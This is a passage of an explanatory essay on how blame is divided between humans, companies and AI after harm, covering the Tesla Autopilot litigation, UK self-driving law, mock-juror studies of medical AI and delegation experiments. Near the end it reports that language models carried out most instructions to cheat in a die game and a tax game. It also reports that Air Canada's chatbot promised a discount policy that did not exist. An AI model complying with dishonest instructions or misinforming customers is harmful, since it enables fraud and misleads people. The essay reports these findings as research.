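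Someone in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

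Elish's main examples predate self-driving cars. In the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the blame went to operators who misread the state of the reactor, although their instruments had wrongly indicated that a stuck-open valve was closed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They handled it badly, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at manual flying.

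The Tempe crash fits this pattern only in part. Vasquez could have prevented it by doing her job, so she wasn't an innocent scapegoat. But the consequences do fit the pattern, because she was the only one who faced criminal charges, even though the NTSB described a car that couldn't recognise a woman with a bicycle and a company that relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful stretches.

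The Path Model of Blame predicts that people will blame someone less for a harm if that person lacked the capacity to prevent it. People don't seem to do so fully with partly automated cars. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that people gave the driver most of the blame even when they saw the driver as less able to prevent the crash. They also note that drivers find it difficult to take over immediately when the automation fails, although the makers of these cars require it.

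Blaming a human for a crash they could hardly have prevented is the situation Elish describes, so it is better evidence for a moral crumple zone than the double-error stories. When both the human and the machine err, the human may get more blame simply because they did something worse.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

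McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, and they took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom issued before the trial, sets out the agreed and disputed facts. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never braked. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers activate Autopilot on country roads like this one. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car in park, then drove on with Autopilot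 working again. Tesla had recorded this but had not significantly restricted his use.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had also encouraged people to trust the system too much. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. However, he did not claim to remember being misled by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and said Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase.

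Other facts in the order helped Tesla. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 miles per hour limit that Autopilot would otherwise have kept to. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". It argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it, that Autopilot met or exceeded industry standards, and that a safety feature can embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many more people. By Tesla's summary, the plaintiffs alleged that Autopilot was defective in design because it worked on roads it wasn't meant for, did too little to make McGee pay attention,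 and didn't brake automatically for objects outside the car's lane.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Reuters (2025), it set compensatory damages, which make up for the loss, at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant, so the verdict did not oblige him to pay the rest. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

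The jury's shares of fault resemble the result that Awad and colleagues found for double errors, with the human blamed more than the machine. The verdict doesn't clearly confirm that result, because McGee had repeatedly admitted fault, and jurors who considered only what each side had done could easily have reached the same split. The damages contradict the idea that juries let carmakers off, since the party with a third of the fault was ordered to pay almost twice the entire compensatory award.

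Earlier juries had sided with Tesla. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* describes two verdicts for the company in 2023, in Los Angeles and in Riverside, California. Jurors in the Los Angeles case told Reuters that they blamed the distracted driver because Tesla had warned drivers about the system. In Riverside the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which also notes that Benavides was the first case in which the victim was a third party. That may have mattered a great deal, because jurors who think a driver accepted the risks of Autopilot can decide that the driver should bear the loss, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had not accepted those risks.

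Tesla says instead that the plaintiffs' lawyers inflamed the jury with Musk's predictions, other crashes, and accusations that Tesla had hidden data from the car. This explanation is close to Alicke's view that disliking someone distorts blame. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs showed that Tesla had evidence it had denied having. Tesla replies that the judge found no bad faith.

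Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is a brief that the Chamber filed in support of Tesla on 9 July 2026.

Much of the appeal is about the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law rules them out when a manufacturer met industry standards and tried to reduce the risks, and when someone else was mainly at fault. For the last point, it relies on the jury's 67% figure. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025.

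If the punitive damages survive, the court still has to decide how large they can be. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla wants the court to count only its own share of those, which would reduce the $200 million award to about $128 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the award to the size of its share, about $43 million. However, the award is only about one and a half times the full $129 million in compensatory damages. The blame that jurors put on the driver could therefore reduce both Tesla's share of the compensatory damages and the limit on its punitive damages.

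The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed the cap. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, objects that the cap would weaken the one mechanism that makes Tesla pay for overselling its driver-assistance systems. Electrek also criticises a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026.

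### The person in the seat under British law

Britain has tried to settle part of the question of blame before crashes happen. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and their senior managers can also commit crimes by withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false safety information.

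While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still keep the car insured and roadworthy and stay fit to drive. The car can issue what the Act calls a transition demand, which must give them enough time to take over. When that time runs out, they are responsible again. Some authorised vehicles will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will oversee those journeys.

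Vasquez and McGee would get no immunity under these rules. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed a human to watch the road, so neither would count as self-driving, and the human would legally remain the driver. The Act applies to cars like McGee's mainly through its marketing rules, which make it an offence to promote a driver-assistance system in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive by itself. The US road safety regulator had raised that concern about the name "Autopilot".

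The Act therefore removes the moral crumple zone when the machine does all the driving, but largely leaves it in place when the driving is shared. The transition demand could also create a new crumple zone. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need time to understand the road, and if they crash just after the deadline, the blame returns to them. How fair that is will depend on how much time the regulations require the car to give. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so no British court has yet had to decide such a case.

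## Doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice

Unlike a car on Autopilot, which keeps going until the driver intervenes, a medical AI that only gives advice has no effect on the patient until a doctor acts on it. Most legal experts therefore regard the AI as a tool and the doctor as responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A harmed patient will usually sue the doctor first, and perhaps the hospital that employs the doctor.

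In an American malpractice case, the jury decides whether a reasonable doctor could have acted as the defendant did. The traditional benchmark is what other doctors customarily do, and AI makes that benchmark uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that using AI isn't yet customary and failing to use it isn't yet negligent. Doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a right one.

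Court records don't yet show whether doctors face more legal risk when they follow an AI's advice or when they reject it. Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases for a 2024 policy brief, but the 51 decisions they examined in detail involved injuries from all kinds of software, in and outside medicine. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) has only recently received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Researchers have therefore used mock jurors to study the question.

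### Five times the usual dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses a system called Oncology-AI. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a high rating means a low risk of liability.

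Some legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI to personalise treatment, because juries would punish any departure from standard care. Others expected juries to favour following the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues predicted that both standard care and the AI's advice would affect jurors' judgments, and their results supported this. They surveyed 2,060 people in March 2020 and excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356. The results followed the same pattern when everyone was included.

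In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, so the researchers recruited 248 German doctors as well as 1,358 members of the German public.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
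|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but the article's confidence intervals show that this is a misprint.)

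In the 2020 column, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI supported the dose given. The AI's support therefore raised ratings nearly twice as much as standard care did. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice was rated more reasonable than one who gave the usual dose against that advice.

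Hindsight probably explains part of this. Because the treatment always fails, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice seems to have rejected correct advice, and Tobia and colleagues describe those versions that way. But the story doesn't say that the other dose would have worked. Participants who assumed it would have worked may have blamed the doctor for being wrong when the AI was right, which is different from thinking that doctors should generally follow an AI's advice.

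Tobia and colleagues also predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But in the newer American data, from 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points, about a third of what it added in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues present their study as a successful replication, and the order of the four ratings did replicate, but a doctor in 2023 had much less to gain from agreeing with the AI. Some of the drop may come from differences in how the two studies worded the question.

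German doctors were more lenient than the German or American public, and they saw accepting nonstandard advice as just as reasonable as accepting standard advice. The German public gave the AI's support less weight than Americans did, especially when the dose was nonstandard. All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave a nonstandard dose, going against both the AI and usual practice.

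### A bleed that the AI caught

Every doctor in these stories had an AI to consult, so the ratings can't show whether having one makes a doctor's legal position better or worse. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues included a comparison without AI in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its two cases. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient dies after a delay in treatment.

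More than 1,300 members of the public each read one version of the same case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the percentages.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
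|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People blamed the radiologist more often when the AI had found the problem, by about 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the cancer case. They didn't blame the radiologist significantly less often when the AI had also missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

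Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans for bleeds, flags 100 and clears 900. If half of the flags are false, 50 of the 100 flagged patients have no bleed. If 1% of the clear results are wrong, 9 of the 900 cleared patients have a bleed that the AI missed. Radiologists call the 50% figure the false discovery rate and the 1% figure the false omission rate.

In the brain case, telling participants about the false alarms removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, and support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, support fell by less than 6 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 130 people in each group. Error rates are therefore a less dependable defence than the brain case suggests. Bernstein's team thinks the results may differ because of how severe people thought each illness and outcome was.

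Bernstein explains the effect of the error rates by saying that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% false alarm rate better than the 1% error rate, which is low but still made participants kinder to the radiologist. Participants may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a reliable AI missed it.

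If so, participants were using the rates as evidence about the particular scan, and disclosure would help doctors only when the rates support their decision. A radiologist who ignored an alarm from a system with 5% false alarms might be worse off once the jury heard that figure, though the study didn't test this.

### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, the same research group published a follow-up in *Nature Health*, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which varied the radiologist's workflow but not the AI. In it, 282 participants read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged but the radiologist missed. The patient was given a drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of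 participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it.

The lower figure is close to the 56.3% for the radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, so the extra reading seems to remove the penalty. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is odd, because the radiologist who read the scan once had contradicted the AI. A simpler explanation is that reading the scan twice shows more care. It may also matter that the radiologist who read it twice formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it can't separate these explanations.

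### Agreeing with the AI to stay out of court

Radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to follow an AI's advice if jurors punish them more for overruling an AI that was right than for making the same mistake with no AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that this caution leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients and higher healthcare costs for everyone.

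In the example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who never contradicted an alarm would catch 50 bleeds but also treat 50 people without a bleed as if they had one. A stroke patient wrongly treated this way could miss out on a drug they needed. Mock trials are less likely to include such patients, because researchers write cases about missed diagnoses.

Two things weaken the incentive to follow the AI. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as on how a jury would see it afterwards, so a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong can avoid a lawsuit by overruling it and treating the patient correctly. Bernstein's results also suggest that agreeing with an AI that turns out to be wrong offers little protection, since the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed did not do significantly better than the one with no AI.

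Doctors also don't always defer to AI when no lawsuit is in prospect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared agentic and non-agentic versions of OpenAI's o3 model. Physicians relied on wrong answers at a rate of 23.9% with the agentic version and 27.4% with the non-agentic one. They distrusted correct answers at a rate of 4.6% with the agentic version and 52.9% with the non-agentic one. At least with the non-agentic version, excessive distrust was the bigger problem, and a legal incentive to agree with the AI might have improved some decisions.

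Deferring to an AI can even be good for patients. The magazine *Physicians Practice* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay which argues that where an AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it also outperforms the two together, so human corrections do more harm than good. A rule such as "don't overrule the AI" would be sensible for those tasks but dangerous for others, and a doctor facing a particular patient may not know which kind of task it is. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden that assistive AI may place on doctors "almost superhuman" (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025).

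Some doctors might avoid the problem by not looking at the AI's advice. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians and showed them a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians compared it with the pop-up warnings about dangerous drugs in their patient record systems, where they must click to confirm that they have reviewed the risks. Those clicks are recorded and carry legal responsibility. The physicians didn't know whether opening the AI's recommendation would count the same way, or how a court would treat it, and said this uncertainty would lead them to avoid it. One said that "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." Some also worried about correcting the tool's mistakes, because a ticked feedback box might be used in a lawsuit.

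These are 19 people's reactions to an imaginary tool, and doctors using a good AI under deadline may behave differently. But Bernstein's percentages suggest the worry is reasonable, because the radiologist who used no AI was judged less harshly than the one who overruled a correct AI. Avoiding AI may not stay legally safe for long. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that, once a tool is accurate and standard in a field, a doctor could be negligent for not using it.

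### The developer and the clinician who recommended it

The doctor was the only person on trial in all these experiments, so mock jurors couldn't blame anyone else. Doctors who take the blame for an AI's failure may be in a moral crumple zone, but these experiments are not good evidence of that. Surveys suggest that the public and physicians assign responsibility differently. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions.

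In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado had 298 participants read about a patient whose clinician, Carol, recommends a mental health service. In half the stories, the service is BeBetter, an AI assistant made by a company that Alex founded. In the rest, it is a helpline that Alex founded, and a human named Ben answers the call. BeBetter or Ben responds warmly, follows a script or is uncaring. A few hours later, the patient self-harms. Participants rated Carol, Alex and either BeBetter or Ben separately, from 0 to 100.

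Participants blamed the AI and the human therapist, Ben, about equally, however warm the response was. When Ben was uncaring, they blamed him much more than Alex or Carol, but when the AI was uncaring, they didn't blame it significantly more than either of them. Average blame across the three parties was also higher in the AI stories. Since the AI and Ben got similar ratings, most of the extra blame presumably fell on Alex and Carol.

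One participant wrote that Carol should have done more research on BeBetter. Another wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives", and a third said a computer program can't be culpable. When the AI followed a script or was uncaring, participants saw Carol as less of a cause of the harm than the AI, but their blame ratings for the two didn't differ significantly. A clinician who recommends a tool may therefore share the blame for what it does even though, unlike the radiologist, they had no chance to overrule it.

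Participants also thought that the human therapist could foresee the outcome better than the AI could, except when both were warm. The Path Model of Blame predicts that less foresight leads to less blame, but participants did not blame the AI less. Qiao and colleagues suspect a bias against AI. Another possibility is that some of the blame given to BeBetter was meant for its founder, who participants thought could foresee the outcome better than the AI when it followed a script or was uncaring. The sample is small for so many comparisons, with about 50 people reading each version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the parties.

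The American Medical Association, the country's biggest physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants AI companies to disclose performance data, which would give defence lawyers the kind of error rates that helped Bernstein's radiologist.

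The protection probably wouldn't have helped that radiologist, because the AI had found the bleed and the harm came from overruling it. Protecting doctors who follow a faulty AI, but not those who reject a correct one, would strengthen the incentive to defer.

The association also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular AI product. Ordinary people may be open to that. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites experiments in which people blamed institutions more when care involving AI went wrong.

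## Organisations that hand decisions to algorithms

A hospital that makes its doctors use an AI still has a doctor between the system and the patient. Many organisations let software set a price, reject a job applicant or answer a customer without anyone in between. When the result is bad, they can blame the software.

In 2017, ticket prices on German domestic flights jumped after Lufthansa's biggest competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". He meant that companies shouldn't escape blame this way, and *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether they do.

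### Leniency towards people who delegate

Feier and colleagues had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles each. Every participant then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was a fellow participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. Participants saw a chart of the substitute's errors before they chose. The computer then picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other person got the bonus if it was right.

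The people whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4. They didn't know what the chooser had done, so they named an amount for each possible case.

| What the chooser did | Average change in pay, substitute was a person | Average change in pay, substitute was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used own answers, right | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| Delegated, right | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |
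| Used own answers, wrong | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| Delegated, wrong | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

After a wrong answer, choosers who had delegated to the algorithm got about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person got about 10 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another human.

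The data don't fully support that conclusion. The experiment compared delegating with doing the work oneself, separately for each substitute, but didn't test whether the 44 cents were reliably more than the 10. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the p-value for that comparison at about 0.2, so the experiment doesn't really show that machines shield people better than humans do. People who delegated to the algorithm also seemed to earn slightly more when the answer was right (32 cents, p = 0.106), so some participants may simply have approved of using it. The average is positive in every row, so participants mostly weren't punishing anyone, and "blame" here means a smaller tip.

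### Discrimination and motive

Discrimination often involves ill will, and much of the anger about it concerns the motive. Amazon once built a program to screen job applications, and it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and says it never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, uses a similar story about a firm called AeonTech, which hires almost no women because the first round of screening gives them lower ratings than men. In one version a human resources specialist does the screening, and in the other a self-learning algorithm does.

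Among 770 Americans, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and that difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. The effect is probably real but modest. A first sample of 240 people did not show it clearly, so the researchers recruited more. Five further studies found the effect, but it was small (*d* = 0.26) in the largest, which had about 1,500 participants in Britain.

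Ignorance about computers doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a sample of 155 Norwegian technology workers, it was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

Bigman and colleagues also changed the apparent motive by describing the people who had made the algorithm. When the makers ran a company known for hostility to women, outrage was about as high as for a human discriminator (5.83 against 5.85 on a 7-point scale). When the makers were a women-led company with equal pay, outrage fell to 4.96. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference may reflect dislike of the sexist company rather than a judgment about its product.

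All these participants rated their outrage at the discrimination. In three other studies, the researchers asked what people thought of AeonTech itself, which would matter more to the company.

| What participants rated (0–100) | Human did the screening | Algorithm did the screening |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discriminatory act | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of any discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
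| Outrage at the company, after learning of it | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| Blame, punishment and anger towards the company, combined | 59.7 | 54.4 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

Before they learned about any discrimination, people were already somewhat angry at the company for letting an algorithm screen applicants. Once they learned about it, they were about equally angry whether a person or an algorithm had done the screening. Bigman and colleagues correctly stress that outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm, but a company accused of discrimination has to deal with all of the anger, including what was there before.

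Participants in that study rated the company with the algorithm about five points lower on a combined measure of blame, punishment and anger. They judged two companies side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. Companies with algorithms also got less credit when their screening favoured women (41.9 against 50.8).

The 17-point difference in liability is the largest in the table and the easiest to misread as leniency. The 225 participants, all men, rated the company's liability after reading that the law required proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who thinks software can't be prejudiced should therefore rate the company less liable, even if they feel no more lenient towards it. American law also recognises claims against practices that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage, but the researchers didn't ask about those.

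It isn't settled whether people see less prejudice in algorithms than in humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the different results. If people can see either more or less prejudice in an algorithm, a company can't count on using one to soften their reaction.

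### Whether blame for the AI spares the company

An organisation could also benefit if people blamed the AI and therefore blamed others less. Lima and colleagues warn of "agency laundering", in which the makers of a system distance themselves from something morally suspect by blaming the algorithm. Their example is Facebook, which said its algorithm had created antisemitic advertising categories by itself. Danaher had a similar worry about robot manufacturers.

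For their bail experiments, Lima and colleagues used real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Each participant judged eight cases, four with an AI and four with a human. They rated the AI or the human on eight senses of "responsible".

| Sense of "responsible" | Example of what participants agreed or disagreed with | AI compared with human |
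|---|---|---|
| Obligation | It should make sure the defendant's rights are protected | Lower |
| Task | Protecting those rights is its job | Lower |
| Authority | It is in charge of preventing further offences | Lower |
| Power | It has the necessary skills | Lower |
| Answerability | It should justify its decision | Slightly lower as adviser, similar as decision-maker |
| Cause | Its decision led to the outcome | Similar |
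| Blame or praise | It deserves blame or praise for the outcome | Blame similar, praise lower as decision-maker |
| Liability | It should compensate those harmed | Similar |

The Path Model of Blame predicts less blame for an agent that has less duty and less ability to prevent a harm. Participants thought the AI had less of both, yet they blamed it about as much as the human. Lima and colleagues point out that people saw the two as equally causal, and causation comes first in the model. A simpler explanation is that participants assigned little blame to either, which left the ratings little room to differ. Blame and liability were the senses of responsibility they were least willing to apply, whether the judge was a human or a program.

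Nobody rated the court that had decided to use the program. Lima and colleagues suspect that participants may have expected the court or the government to compensate people, which would help explain the low liability ratings. Participants agreed most strongly that whoever makes or advises on a bail decision should justify it. COMPAS can produce a score, but someone at the court would have to explain why a score justified keeping a person in jail.

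Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) asked about the organisation in three experiments, reported in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In each, a robot called George works for a car-parts maker, where a woman called Lucy maintains the machines. George crushes Lucy's head and kills her in the first experiment, and cuts her finger in the second. In the third, it ignores her commands, and the company loses about a fifth of its quarterly profit. Some participants read that George had malfunctioned, and others that it had acted on purpose because it had learned that it worked faster without her.

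The table gives average blame on a 7-point scale that combined questions about blame, condemnation and punishment.

| Harm | Robot: accident | Robot: on purpose | Company: accident | Company: on purpose | Developers: accident | Developers: on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy dies | 2.93 | 4.35 | 5.52 | 5.33 | 5.94 | 6.13 |
| Lucy cuts her finger | 2.00 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
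| Company loses profit | 2.37 | 3.57 | 3.98 | 4.57 | 4.56 | 5.46 |

Participants blamed the robot, George, much more when it meant to do harm, but this didn't shift blame away from the humans. In the case where Lucy died, the company got only slightly less blame when the robot had acted on purpose, and the difference wasn't significant. In the two milder cases, the company and the developers got more blame when the robot had acted on purpose. The developers got the most blame in every version, and the company came second. Participants who blamed George more didn't blame the company less. The two ratings were unrelated in the first experiment and rose together slightly in the other two.

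This result agrees with most of the earlier experiments that used separate ratings, in which blame for a machine was added to blame for the humans. No version of the Lucy scenario had a human employee attack her, so the experiments can't show whether the company would have been blamed more for employing a violent person than for installing a violent robot.

### Vague instructions

All of this concerns what other people think after something has gone wrong. A manager who expects others to put some of the blame on a machine might also act differently beforehand.

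Feier and colleagues found little sign that people delegate more readily to an algorithm than to a person. About 56% of their participants delegated when the substitute was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who delegated tended to think they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a legitimate reason to delegate.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask a machine to do. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

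| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figures were nearly the same in the first study, where 597 people had no choice about delegating, and in a second study of 801 people, where those assigned a program could still report for themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever kind of program they had. The dial made cheating comfortable, but this didn't lead more people to delegate. Most of those who used the dial did cheat.

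The dial figure is a little unfair because it counts anyone who chose any of the seven settings other than full accuracy as a cheat. But the main results still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

They attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing "if 1, report 6" is obviously lying, but someone who turns a dial towards profit lets the program produce the false report and can claim not to have known exactly what it would do. Businesses can give similar instructions. One rent-setting algorithm, which its sellers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", ended up fixing prices unlawfully.

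Plain-language instructions didn't have the same effect as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions, they described about a quarter of them as requests for some cheating, and they made such requests of humans about as often as of AI models. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating from AI models than from humans.

The bigger difference was in how often humans and language models obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, although the researchers paid them to comply. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Newer models may well refuse more often. Of the warnings the researchers tried, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best.

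An organisation that replaces a clerk with a program may therefore lose someone who would have refused, which is arguably a bigger worry than a small reduction in blame. Köbis and colleagues don't show that the person who sets the dial is blamed less. They did not ask anyone to judge the participants, and an onlooker might think it reckless to turn a dial to "maximize profit" without asking what it does.

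### A chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. According to *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

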